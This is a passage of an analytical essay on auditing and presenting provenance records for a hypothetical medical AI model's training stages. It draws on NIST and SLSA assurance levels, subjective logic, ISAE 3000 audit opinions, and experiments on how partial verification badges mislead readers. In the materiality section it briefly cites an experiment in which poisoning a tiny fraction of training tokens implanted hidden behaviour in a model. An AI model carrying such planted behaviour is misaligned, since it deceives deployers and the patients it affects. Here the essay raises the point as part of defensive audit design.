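The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a similar problem with its rules for logging in to government services. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013) used one four-level scale for how an agency checks a person's identity, what password or device the person uses, and how one system passes the result to another. The guideline included a section on calculating a single overall level.

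*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017) dropped the level of assurance "as a single ordinal". Agencies now choose one level for checking identity, another for authentication and, if one system vouches for a user to another, a third for the message that does so. An important reason was that a service may need to know that the same person has returned without needing to know who they are. With a single scale, requiring strong authentication also meant requiring a strong identity check, so such a service had to collect personal information it didn't need.

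The combined scale had also hidden poor combinations. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), level 2 in practice meant checking someone's identity reasonably well and then protecting the account with only a password. An executive order prohibited this when personal information was involved. Controls for one step don't by default address the risks of another, according to the same page. Likewise, more proof of the adapter stage can't replace an audit of the medical data.

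NIST kept the separate levels when it revised the guidelines in July 2025. The comparison with training lineages is inexact. Meeting level 3 in any of NIST's categories also meets levels 1 and 2, but the four backings aren't cumulative, since a developer can prove a stage without having it audited. In both cases, somebody still has to combine the separate ratings. Grassi and colleagues include a table of which identity and authentication levels an agency may use together.

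### Whether a stage should inherit its ancestors' rating

If the weakest-link rule applied to the stage labels themselves, the adapter stage could not be labeled "proved" unless every earlier stage was also proved. The SLSA project considered a similar rule for software and rejected it. A build's SLSA level depends only on that build, not on the levels of its components.

SLSA argues that an inherited level would force everyone to work forward from the start of the supply chain. Nobody further down could make progress until those above had finished, and people would have to work on the least risky component first. With separate ratings, teams can improve different parts at the same time and begin where the risk is greatest. SLSA draws this lesson from Google's experience with other security controls.

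The point about blocked progress applies to training. The medical company can't audit developer A's pretraining, let alone prove it. If it therefore had to label all its own stages "claimed", however strong the evidence for them, it would have no reason to pay for an attestation quote or a proof.

The point about risk is hard to apply here. In W4's lineage, the earliest stage has 98.9 per cent of the compute, most of the data and the weakest evidence, so it is the riskiest stage for many questions. Starting with that stage would often make sense, but nobody is able to do it.

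SLSA's argument is about how to award ratings, but a hospital deciding whether to use W4 still has to combine them. SLSA's levels are meant to be combined to describe the security of a whole supply chain. So the record should rate each stage on its own evidence, and the reader should apply the weakest-link rule when asking a particular question. The record should not store the combined result as a property of W4, because the result is different for each question and goes out of date when any stage changes.

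Within a single stage, however, SLSA's requirements do cover the whole chain of systems that help to produce the evidence about a build, even indirectly. For instruction tuning, the equivalent chain is everything the quote relies on, from the processor to whoever had custody of the server. If any part of it fails, the stage can no longer be labelled "attested".

### Labels, probabilities and subjective logic

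Labels such as "claimed" and "audited" are easy to assign and hard to mistake for measurements. But they work poorly for long chains and corroborated claims, because ten attested stages get the same label as one, and a claim supported by a good test is still labelled "claimed".

Probabilities can handle both, but somebody has to estimate how likely each statement is to be true. Suppose the hospital can only narrow the estimates to 0.5 to 0.9 for a claim, 0.8 to 0.95 for an audit, 0.85 to 0.99 for an attestation and 0.99 to 0.9999 for a proof. If the statements may depend on each other in any way, the chance that all four hold is between 0.14 and 0.90, which is too wide a range to base a decision on.

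The numbers are more useful for setting priorities. If the entries are independent, making one of them certain divides the combined probability by that entry's probability. The gain is greatest for the least probable entry, so the hospital only has to identify that entry.

A single probability also can't distinguish between evidence that conflicts and evidence that is missing. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, tries to keep these apart. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the usual form of an opinion about a statement:

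(b, d, u, a), with b + d + u = 1.

Here b is belief, d is disbelief, u is uncertainty and a is the base rate, the probability one would give the statement without any evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinions (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) both give 0.70. The first would suit a hospital that had seen many such claims checked and found three in ten false. The second fits developer A better, because there is a little evidence in its favour, none against it, and much that nobody has checked. Lowering the base rate to 0.2 would leave the first probability at 0.70 and reduce the second to 0.52.

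Subjective logic also has a rule for second-hand opinions, called discounting. If the hospital's trust in an auditor is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the auditor's opinion of the medical stage is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the hospital's own opinion becomes

(b₁b₂, b₁d₂, d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂).

If trust in the auditor is (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) and the auditor's opinion is (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the result is (0.72, 0.016, 0.264). Distrust of the auditor becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief, which seems right because an unreliable auditor's approval doesn't show that the stage went wrong.

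Researchers disagree about the best discounting rule. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) examines a simple alternative under which a source's complete disbelief carries over in full, however little anyone trusts the source. The paper questions this because discounting should generally increase uncertainty, and it proposes a family of rules that increase it by different amounts. Two hospitals using different rules could therefore start with the same opinions and reach different results.

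Shared causes are a more serious problem. To combine opinions about the same event, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses cumulative fusion, in which the combined uncertainty is

u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions are added, which is appropriate when the evidence is independent. But suppose a consultant reads the audit report and repeats its conclusion. Fusing the hospital's opinion with an identical copy cuts the uncertainty from 0.264 to 0.152 and raises belief from 0.72 to 0.83, although there is no new evidence. The paper also mentions averaging fusion, which would leave the opinion unchanged here. The hospital has to know that the two reports share a source before it can choose the right operation, so it still has to trace where each opinion came from.

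For a record like W4's, the best choice is words with a stated scope, plus the expression for each conclusion so that readers can combine the entries themselves. A reader with a spending decision can add rough probabilities in private notes. Subjective logic could suit an insurer that handles hundreds of audits, because the insurer would have counts to put in. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains that opinions rest on amounts of positive and negative evidence, and that more evidence means less uncertainty. In the usual conversion, an insurer that had rechecked 18 of an auditor's reports and found all of them correct would have a belief of 18/(18 + 2), or 0.90, and an uncertainty of 0.10. A hospital looking at its first audited model has no such counts, so its opinion would consist mostly of the base rate it chose.

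## Deciding what an auditor checks and what opinion to give

Suppose the medical company hires an auditor to give an opinion on W4 that it can show to the hospital. The auditor receives the completed record and has 30 working days. Checking every entry equally thoroughly would waste much of that time, because the entries that are easiest to check seldom limit the conclusion. A better order of work is:

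1. Write down the exact conclusion that the hospital needs.
2. List the stages and joins it depends on.
3. Run every check that a computer can do: compare the hashes at the joins, then verify the signatures, the attestation quote and the proof.
4. Test the assumptions behind those results, such as who had access to the server and who supplied the verification key.
5. Spend the remaining time on the weakest entry that the conclusion needs.

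### Agreeing on the conclusion

The closest professional rules are in ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) reproduces the text. Before accepting work under it, an auditor must have suitable criteria (the benchmarks for judging the subject) and expect to obtain the evidence that the conclusion requires.

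An auditor has no suitable criteria for checking the claim "No stage used dataset X" until the client defines what counts as using X. Training on an exact copy counts, but the client has to decide whether training on translations of X, or on answers written by another model that learned from X, also counts.

Obtaining the evidence is harder. An auditor who already knows that developer A won't open its pretraining corpus can't expect to reach a conclusion about X, and should offer a narrower one. If the client proposes limits on the work that would prevent the auditor from giving any conclusion, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to decline the engagement, unless the law requires otherwise.

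Once the work has begun, the auditor may change the terms of the engagement only with reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. Without this rule, a company could ask for an opinion on every stage, then narrow the request to the adapter stage if the auditor found a problem in the medical data.

### Two plans for the same record

Let X be an archive of 40,000 discharge letters from a clinic. The table compares the auditor's plan for two conclusions, with invented times.

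| | "No stage behind W4 used dataset X" | "W4 came from W3 by training on D" |
|---|---|---|
| Entries needed | All four stages and the joins between them; no unrecorded training | The adapter stage |
| Machine checks | 2 days: every signature and hash, the quote and the proof | 1 day: the proof and its commitments |
| Assumptions to test | 6 days: custody of the server, the conversions at W2 and W3, the integrity of the logs | 4 days: the source of the verifier and its key, the setup, the seed, any disclosed flaws |
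| Weakest entry that matters | Pretraining | Whether the constraints match program Π |
| Remaining effort | 22 days: searching the training data for X, starting with developer A's | 10 days: an expert review of the constraints |

To reach a conclusion about X, the auditor should contact developer A on the first day. If A refuses access, the conclusion can be rated no higher than "claimed", however much work the auditor does on the later stages, and the auditor should tell the client this before using the other 29 days.

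If A agrees, the auditor can search for X instead of sampling. The medical corpus has about 200 million documents, so a random sample of 3,000 would miss all 40,000 letters about 55 per cent of the time. A program can search the whole corpus for passages from X. By the same arithmetic as for the medical stage, A's corpus would have about 21 trillion tokens, so searching it would take a lot of computation but is still possible. Finding nothing would rule out only recognisable copies, and only if A had shown the auditor the corpus it actually used, since nothing in the record ties that corpus to W1.

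The plan for the adapter stage takes only 15 days. The auditor asks the company to open the commitment to D and confirms that the committed dataset is the one the client means. The auditor also reads Π to check that the learning rate is high enough for the training to have had an effect. Spending time on the attestation quote would not strengthen this conclusion.

Few auditors can judge a proof's constraints themselves. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who uses an outside expert must assess that person's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to follow the work, agree on its scope and judge whether it is adequate. A cryptographer who helped to build the proof system would be competent but hardly objective. The amended rules on outside experts in IAASB (2026) apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

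The auditor must also follow up conflicting or doubtful evidence and consider what else it affects. For example, if a log from the medical stage was altered, the auditor should re-examine the adapter data, because the same company supplied the tags for that data.

### Two levels of assurance in one report

Accountants often have strong evidence for one part of a report and weaker evidence for another. They distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports whether anything suggested a material error. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) classes an audit of financial statements as reasonable assurance and a review as limited assurance.

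Limited assurance must still raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. An auditor who finds signs of a material error must investigate until the matter is settled.

One report can give both reasonable and limited assurance. ISSA 5000, IAASB's standard for sustainability reports, takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's staff FAQ of August 2025. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a sample in which the auditor gives reasonable assurance on a company's climate disclosures and limited assurance on everything else. Each part has its own heading and conclusion. The auditor also summarises the work behind the limited conclusion, and IAASB warns against wording that makes this work sound like reasonable assurance.

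A report on W4 could use the same layout. If the auditor had full access to the evidence for the adapter stage but only interviews and a written description for the medical stage, they could give reasonable assurance on the adapter stage and limited assurance on the medical one. However, the assurance levels do not correspond to the four backings. An auditor who never looked into the custody of the server could give at most limited assurance on the attested stage, even though the quote is genuine.

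The nearest equivalent to pretraining is the previous year's data in a sustainability report. In another of the samples, nobody had checked most of that data. The auditor mentions this in a separate paragraph and still gives a clean conclusion on the current year, because errors in the previous year's emissions need not make the current year's wrong. But W4 inherits its weights from W1, so if the conclusion depends on pretraining that nobody checked, the auditor has to modify the opinion itself, not just add a note.

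### Relying on another auditor

A different auditor examined the medical stage earlier in 2026, and the new auditor wants to avoid repeating that work. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who uses another's work must judge whether it is adequate and be involved in it enough to accept responsibility for the overall conclusion. IAASB's ISA 600 sets similar rules for groups of companies. The group auditor directs and reviews the work of the auditors who examine the subsidiaries, is responsible for the opinion on the whole group, and normally doesn't mention the other auditors in the report. Brundage and colleagues likewise want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including the parts done by subcontractors. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

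ISA 600 assumes more control than the auditor of W4 has. A parent company can usually make a subsidiary give auditors access to its records, and the group auditor can give the other auditors instructions before they start. The auditor of W4 starts after the medical audit has ended, and the medical company can't make developer A do anything.

The new auditor should ask for the earlier auditor's working papers and repeat a few of the checks, beginning with the hash of W2. If the earlier auditor refuses, the new auditor can do what the IAASB suggests when another firm checked last year's figures. The new report would state who did the earlier work, the level of assurance, the result and the date, and would exclude that work from its own opinion, so that the hospital knows it is relying on two auditors.

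### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

The form of an opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the consequences reach. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. It is pervasive, roughly speaking, if its effects go beyond one part of the report or undermine the report as a whole. IAASB's samples follow this scheme:

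| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified: correct "except for" its effects | Adverse: the report is wrong |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified: correct "except for" its possible effects | Disclaimer: no conclusion |

If the auditor of W4 finds that the company patched W2 with letters from X, the opinion on "no stage used X" must be adverse rather than qualified, because using even one letter makes the claim false.

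Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, citing accounting standards as a precedent. An adverse inference differs from an adverse opinion, which in the scheme above requires evidence of an error. Missing evidence leads to a qualification or a disclaimer. In W4's case, a refusal by developer A would also be weak grounds for suspicion, because A isn't the client and may have promised its data suppliers confidentiality.

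The comparison with financial audits is weakest on materiality. A financial auditor can set a threshold in money and say that no error above it is likely to remain, and a bank can confirm how much cash a company holds. An auditor can treat compute the same way, because it is a quantity and a cloud provider can confirm the hours it billed. But no amount of compute is small enough to ignore when the question is about data or hidden behaviour. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoning 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens was enough to implant hidden behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know whether an extra stage took place usually can't put a limit on the effects it might have had.

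### Three model opinions

The opinions below are invented and shortened.

**Unqualified but narrow**

> In our opinion, running training program Π on the committed model W3 and committed dataset D produced the committed model W4, within the rounding margin stated in the record. On 5 October 2026 we verified a zero-knowledge proof covering every training step. A cryptographer independent of the company reviewed the proof's constraints for us. We give no opinion on the origin of W3, the contents of D or the model that customers use. This opinion lapses if anyone discloses a flaw that could affect this version of the proof system.

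This opinion is as strong as the evidence allows, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about 99.999 per cent of the compute.

**Qualified**

> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the matter below, the record fairly describes the three stages from W1 to W4, in all material respects, under the criteria in Annex 1. The company has lost its compute records for 14 January 2025, one of the five days of medical pretraining. We therefore could not confirm about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifth of that stage's total. We give no opinion on the pretraining that produced W1. This opinion lapses if anyone finds an altered log or discloses an attack that could have forged the hardware report.

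The gap affects only one figure because the training logs for that day survive. If the logs had disappeared as well, the auditor couldn't tell what data the company used that day. The uncertainty would extend to W2 and everything trained from it, and the auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

**Disclaimed**

> The company engaged us to give an opinion on whether any training stage behind W4 used dataset X. After we accepted the work, developer A withdrew its offer of access to the corpus and logs for the pretraining that produced W1. That stage accounts for about 99 per cent of the compute, and we found no other way to establish whether it used X. We therefore do not express a conclusion.

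The disclaimer doesn't mention that the proof passed verification or that the later stages contained no trace of X. The IAASB's sample disclaimer also omits the summary of work that limited-assurance reports normally include, presumably because a list of successful checks would look like partial approval. If the company wants credit for the proof, it can commission the narrow opinion separately.

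### When a claimed stage is acceptable

The auditor reports on the evidence, but the hospital decides whether to accept a stage backed only by a claim. This decision is easiest when the conclusion doesn't depend on that stage, as with the conclusion about training on D.

Corroboration can also be enough, but only for the part of the claim that somebody tested, such as W1's ancestry or an upper limit on its compute.

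Low stakes are a third reason. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the claim is false, and that a false claim would cost it $50,000. The expected loss is $15,000, far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic level of audit. If a false claim would cost $10 million, the expected loss would be $3 million, and an audit that removed most of the risk might be worthwhile even if it were expensive.

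The hospital can also accept a claim if somebody agrees to pay if it is false. A warranty gives the developer a reason to check its facts and moves some of the loss away from the hospital. It works only if the hospital can discover the falsehood and the developer can afford to pay, and money doesn't restore a patient's privacy. For a base model the medical company downloaded, there may be nobody to sue, since open licences usually exclude warranties. The medical company could give its own warranty on the pretraining, but it knows little more about that stage than the hospital does. Insurance is not a dependable substitute either. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, while others sell policies designed for it.

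### The case for refusing every claimed stage

Some relying parties may prefer the simpler rule of rejecting any model with a claimed stage for high-stakes uses. Most of the data enters during pretraining, and behaviour planted there can survive the later stages and be missed by tests. If W4 could change prescriptions without a doctor's approval, a false claim about pretraining might injure patients before anyone noticed. A strict rule also gives developers a commercial reason to produce evidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that governments should require audits before buying AI for high-stakes sectors, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence, partly because this would help the audit market grow. They don't propose rejecting every claimed stage.

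The rule would exclude nearly every existing base model, however well it performed. For many older models, nobody can now produce the missing evidence, so the developer would have to train the model again. At $3 an hour for an H100, repeating W1's 10^24 FLOP of training would cost about $2.1 million, plus staff, data and failed runs. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the computing alone would cost about $79 million. Only the original developer has the corpus needed for retraining, and it may see no reason to spend the money on an old product. The retrained model would also have different weights and need new clinical tests.

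The rule could also make patients less safe if the hospital replaced a well-tested older model with a newer one that had better records but made more medical errors.

A complete refusal seems justified when the conclusion depends on the claimed stage and the hospital has no other way to limit the harm. Both conditions hold for a W4 that changes prescriptions by itself, but not for one that drafts letters for a doctor to read. For other high-stakes uses, the hospital could apply the rule only to base models whose training begins after an announced date, so that their developers have time to arrange for the evidence.

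### When an opinion lapses

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the conditions they rest on and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. A certificate might name the model version, its safety settings and how the company deploys it, and specify which changes require a new review. The auditor can monitor these conditions continuously or put a time limit on the certificate. They recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with checks perhaps once or twice a year for a company's management, after each release or incident for technical decisions, and continuously for the behaviour of a live service. They point to a similar principle in aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But they note that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system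 should trigger a new review.

For training records, this proposal needs separate conditions for when an opinion about a training run lapses and when an opinion about which model the company serves lapses. A finished run can't change, so an opinion about it lapses only if the evidence for it weakens, but the company could stop serving W4 at any moment. If the same conditions covered both, a routine software update would cancel an opinion about a run that ended months earlier.

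For the three model opinions, the consequences might be:

| Event | What to reopen | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discloses a flaw in the proof system | The narrow opinion, and the adapter stage in the qualified one | The evidence for the medical stage and instruction tuning |
| A new attack can forge quotes from the server used for W3 | The qualified opinion | The narrow opinion |
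| Someone finds an altered log from the medical stage | The qualified opinion, and anything else that relied on the company's records | The proof of the adapter stage |
| Developer A opens its corpus | The disclaimer, because the auditor can now do the work | The other two opinions |
| The company deploys a successor to W4 | Any statement about which model is in service | All three opinions, for W4 only |
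| The hospital gives W4 a riskier task | The hospital's decision to accept a claimed stage | All three opinions |

When an opinion lapses, nobody should rely on it until an auditor has looked again. The opinion may still be true, and the auditor may renew it unchanged.

Automatic lapse works only if somebody watches for these events and tells the people relying on the opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, showing each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. Until one exists, the contract should name who monitors each condition and how quickly that person must warn the hospital. It should also set a date on which the opinion lapses unless the auditor confirms it. Otherwise, an opinion that nobody is monitoring would look the same as one that is still valid.

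## Presenting a partly proved record without misleading its readers

Few of the people who rely on W4 will read the full entry for each stage, or even the auditor's opinion. A hospital's board may see one slide about the model, and a doctor may see one line on a login screen. The worry is that a partly proved record will mislead these readers even if every entry in it is true. The argument has four premises:

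1. Readers see a summary and seldom open the record behind it.
2. A zero-knowledge proof is the most impressive item in the summary.
3. Readers extend the proof's credibility to stages it doesn't cover.
4. Developers realise this and prove whichever stage is cheapest.

Experiments provide good evidence that readers extend credibility too far, and some evidence that they read no further than the summary. The evidence that a proof would impress them most is indirect, and the evidence about developers' motives is circumstantial. None of the experiments below used AI training records. Their participants were shoppers, investors, students and social media users, so a hospital's technical staff might respond differently.

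### What people thought the padlock meant

The closest precedent is the padlock that web browsers showed beside a site's address. It meant only that the browser had a secure connection to the site, so a phishing site could have one too. Like the proof of the adapter stage, the padlock stood for a sound but narrow cryptographic guarantee.

Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Each person saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74 per cent said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53 per cent with the settings icon and 50 per cent with no icon.

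Asked what the padlock meant, 74 per cent of survey respondents ticked "the website is secure" and 51 per cent ticked an option saying it was safe to enter data. Only 11 per cent expected a secure connection and nothing else.

The survey gives some support to the premise about summaries. When the researchers asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, only half of those shown a padlock clicked on it, although it led to the browser's security details. The survey gives weaker support to the premise about impressiveness. Only 44 per cent of the people who saw the padlock mentioned it when explaining their judgement, and most people relied on the shop's appearance and content. A familiar shopping symbol may also affect people differently from the words "zero-knowledge proof", which many will never have seen.

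Google redesigned Chrome's padlock icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, according to TechSpot, but the misunderstanding persisted. In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon* that it would remove the padlock. Thurrott quotes Google as saying that many organisations, including the FBI, had published guidance that the icon did not show a site was safe. Google replaced it with a "tune" symbol that it considered more neutral, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

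By then the padlock also did little to distinguish one site from another. TechSpot reports that over 95 per cent of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used secure connections, whereas only 14 per cent of the top million sites had offered them in 2013. A badge for proving any one training stage could become similarly uninformative once adapter proofs are routine.

### Audited material next to unaudited material

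Company reports raise the same problem because they mix audited figures with unaudited text. In 2001 the accounting researcher Hodge gave investors both kinds of material. Those who read it as linked web pages mistook more of the unaudited material for audited than those who read it on paper, and they found the unaudited material more credible. The investors who found it more credible also expected the company to earn more. Labelling the material "AUDITED" or "NOT AUDITED" weakened these effects.

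An audit can also make a figure look more relevant than it is. Anderson, Hobson and Sommerfeldt (2021), in *Auditing Non-GAAP Measures*, tested how participants used profit figures that companies calculate by their own rules instead of the accounting standards. When such a figure was a poor guide to an investment, participants rightly ignored it if it was unaudited but used it if it was audited.

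The hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it gave too much weight to the proof that no adapter example carried the tag "patient record". That statement is very well supported, but it provides little evidence about whether W4 learned from patient records, because the company chose the tags.

### How marks affect the unmarked stages

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how putting warnings on some headlines affects how people judge the unmarked ones. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group saw no warnings, and the other participants saw a "disputed" warning on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The other participants rated false headlines with a warning lower, at 0.187, but rated those without one slightly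 higher, at 0.229. They also rated true headlines higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530 in the control group.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online. This time the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" on twelve of sixteen false headlines. Participants shown the stamps would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 per cent of false headlines in the control group. Of the participants shown the stamps, 38.3 per cent believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

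Pennycook and colleagues show that this inference can be rational. Suppose a reader expects 70 out of 100 statements to be true and thinks checkers have examined half of them without making mistakes. The table shows how likely an unmarked statement is to be true under three marking policies.

| What the checkers mark | Unmarked true statements | Unmarked false statements | Chance that an unmarked statement is true |
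|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they find false | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Only what they find true | 35 | 30 | 54% |
| Both | 35 | 15 | 70% |

A proof badge marks only what somebody has found true, so by the reasoning behind the implied truth effect, it should make a careful reader trust the unproved stages less. The effect therefore doesn't support the worry that a proof will make readers trust those stages more. That would happen only if readers didn't notice where the proof ends, like the investors in Hodge's experiment.

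The effect does apply to records that show only problems. After TEE.fail, the hospital might put a warning on the instruction-tuning stage and leave the other stages unmarked. Some readers would then assume that someone had checked the pretraining and found nothing wrong.

### When accurate labels lower trust too far

Marking every gap also has a drawback. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed, first without and then with details of where each picture or video came from. About half the participants saw some items whose history was labelled "incomplete" or "invalid".

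One of these items was a genuine news article. People who saw it with an "incomplete" label trusted it 0.48 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who saw it with a normal label. On another genuine article, the "invalid" label lowered trust by 1.13 points. Trust in items with normal labels was 0.08 points higher when they appeared in a feed that also contained items labelled incomplete and invalid.

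Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of an item's history with the credibility of its content, even though an authentic photograph can have an incomplete history and a deceptive one can have a complete history. Participants didn't notice their confusion, since they rated their understanding of the labels at 4.11 out of 5 on average. Several asked for traffic-light colours to show what they could trust, which would have made the confusion worse.

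Prominent marks can also undermine the items they are meant to support. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) gave 157 business students an extract from a fictitious textile company's sustainability report. An outside firm had checked either the most important topics or less important ones, and the report identified the checked topics either with green ticks or only in the text of the assurance report. A control group saw an unchecked report.

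Checking the more important topics made the report more credible when only the text identified them, but less credible when the report also used green ticks. Baier and colleagues think the students suspected that the ticks were a false signal. Each group had only about 31 students, so this result needs repeating before anyone designs a record around it, but it suggests that a large green tick is a poor way to present even a well-backed stage.

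### Whether developers prove what is cheap

Companies that pay for assurance often limit its scope. Baier and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 assurance statements on sustainability reports, in which 87 per cent of the statements covered only selected topics or sections. This figure does not show that companies choose the topics that make them look good.

In AI training, the incentive is easy to see. The step proofs for the adapter stage would take a little over nine hours. If they needed four graphics processors at $3 an hour each, the computing would cost about $110. Engineering and an expert review of the constraints would cost more, but the total could still be far below the cost of the most basic company-wide audit.

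An honest company would also prove only the final adapter stage, because that is the stage it has the resources to prove. Proving only that stage is therefore no evidence of an attempt to mislead. The wording of the company's summary is better evidence, especially if the summary mentions the proof and leaves out the pretraining.

### Coverage figures

A correctly calculated percentage can still mislead. One of the four stages behind W4 is proved, so a company could advertise 25 per cent coverage, although that stage used only about 0.001 per cent of the compute. Half the stages are proved or attested, but together they used about 0.1 per cent of the compute.

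The number of stages is also easy to change. The company could save ten checkpoints during the adapter run and issue a proof for each interval of 200 steps. The record would then have 13 stages, 10 of them proved, but it would contain no new evidence.

| Measure | Proved | Proved or attested | Proved, attested or audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Stages, with the adapter run split into ten | 77% | 85% | 92% |
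| Compute | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Training tokens (estimated) | 0.001 to 0.0015% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

If the company splits the adapter run into k stages, the proved share is k/(k + 3), so treating each of the 2,000 steps as a stage would raise it to 99.85 per cent. If developer A instead recorded 100 pretraining intervals as separate stages and the adapter run stayed whole, the share would fall to 1 in 103, or about 1 per cent.

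A company could split a training run into more stages without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by following C2PA's advice to record every intermediate checkpoint. The number of stages then depends on how often the company saved the weights.

The proved share of compute is harder to manipulate, because raising it substantially would require a lot more proved training. But the total includes developer A's own figure for pretraining. If A had used ten times as much compute as it reported, the true proved share would be 0.0001 per cent. A company that advertises a share of compute should therefore label the percentage itself as "claimed".

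A stage's share of the compute is also a poor measure of its influence, as the poisoning and fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed. A proof covering 0.001 per cent of the compute may be very useful to a hospital worried about what the medical company did.

The table estimates tokens from compute, so the shares for data must be close to those for compute. The adapter's share may be slightly higher because adapter training needs less compute per token. These percentages count the data used in proved stages, but the proof covers only the tags, so the proved share of the data's contents is zero.

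No single percentage is a suitable headline for a partly proved record. A hospital can instead ask whether the worst-supported entry its question depends on is proved, attested, audited or only claimed. Splitting a proved stage into ten pieces doesn't change the answer, because the pretraining is still only claimed.

### What a partial proof is good for

The adapter proof is still useful, partly because it narrows down where a falsehood could be. Suppose W4 starts to repeat a passage from a patient's discharge letter. The medical company opens its commitment to D for an auditor, who searches the dataset and doesn't find the letter. Since the proof shows that the adapter stage used D, the auditor can rule out direct training on the letter at that stage and look at the earlier ones. The hospital also knows that the company may not be to blame.

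This works only if the proof covers the fact in dispute and the joins hold. If the auditor had only the proof about tags, the letter could still be in D with the wrong tag. Without evidence for the join at W3, the auditor couldn't be sure that the recorded instruction-tuning stage was the next one to examine. And if the hospital's server isn't running W4, the search starts with the wrong model.

A proof also leaves commitments that later evidence can be checked against. An auditor who examines D next year can check that it is the dataset from the proved run, as long as the company keeps the files and the random padding needed to open the commitment. Developer A's pretraining corpus has no such commitment.

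The remaining argument, the one behind SLSA's separate ratings, is that credit for partial proofs encourages progress. It does so only when each improvement to the evidence earns something extra. If customers reward any record that contains a proof, the company can collect the whole reward for about $110 of computing, and a better audit of the medical data would earn it nothing more. A hospital could provide that extra reward by approving W4 for drafting letters now and listing the evidence it would need before approving riskier uses.

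### Remedies and the evidence for them

Giving unproved stages the same prominence as proved ones has the best experimental support. Pennycook and colleagues tested a version of this approach by adding "TRUE" stamps to twelve of the sixteen true headlines, so that a headline without a stamp was clearly unchecked. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3 to 16.0 per cent. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell from 36.2 to 26.9 per cent, slightly below the control group's 29.8. Hodge's labels also weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

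Readers may take "claimed" to mean "false", as some participants in Feng and colleagues' study seem to have done with "incomplete". Those participants asked for explanations of the terms. Changing the label's name or the icon's design made no significant difference in that study, so the hospital should probably spend its effort on the explanation. "Developer A says so; nobody else has checked" is longer than "claimed" but harder to misread.

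The padlock appeared next to a site's address and led people to judge the whole site. Attaching the label to a conclusion instead of the model addresses this problem. A label reading "Proved: W4 came from W3 by training on D" at least identifies what the proof covers. None of these experiments tested such a label, and Anderson and colleagues' result suggests that it won't be enough if the conclusion is irrelevant to the reader's decision. The hospital should choose the question and have the company answer it, because a company left to choose will pick conclusions it can prove.

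These experiments also didn't test whether putting the weakest relevant stage first helps. The reason to put it first is that many readers read only the summary. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommend giving fuller security information on a second screen, where there is more room. In their survey, that screen made people more willing to buy from the shop, but the only security information on it was that the connection was secure. People can find extra detail reassuring without understanding it, so a link to the full record can't replace a plain statement of the weakness on the first screen.

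There is good indirect evidence for barring a single badge that summarises a training record. Chrome's padlock still misled people after a redesign, and a training record is much more complicated than what the padlock summarised. A badge could also be technically valid but mean very little. The most basic level of detail in C2PA's guidance lets a reader check who signed a model and whether anyone has changed it since, so a badge at that level would be correct even for a model with no recorded training history.

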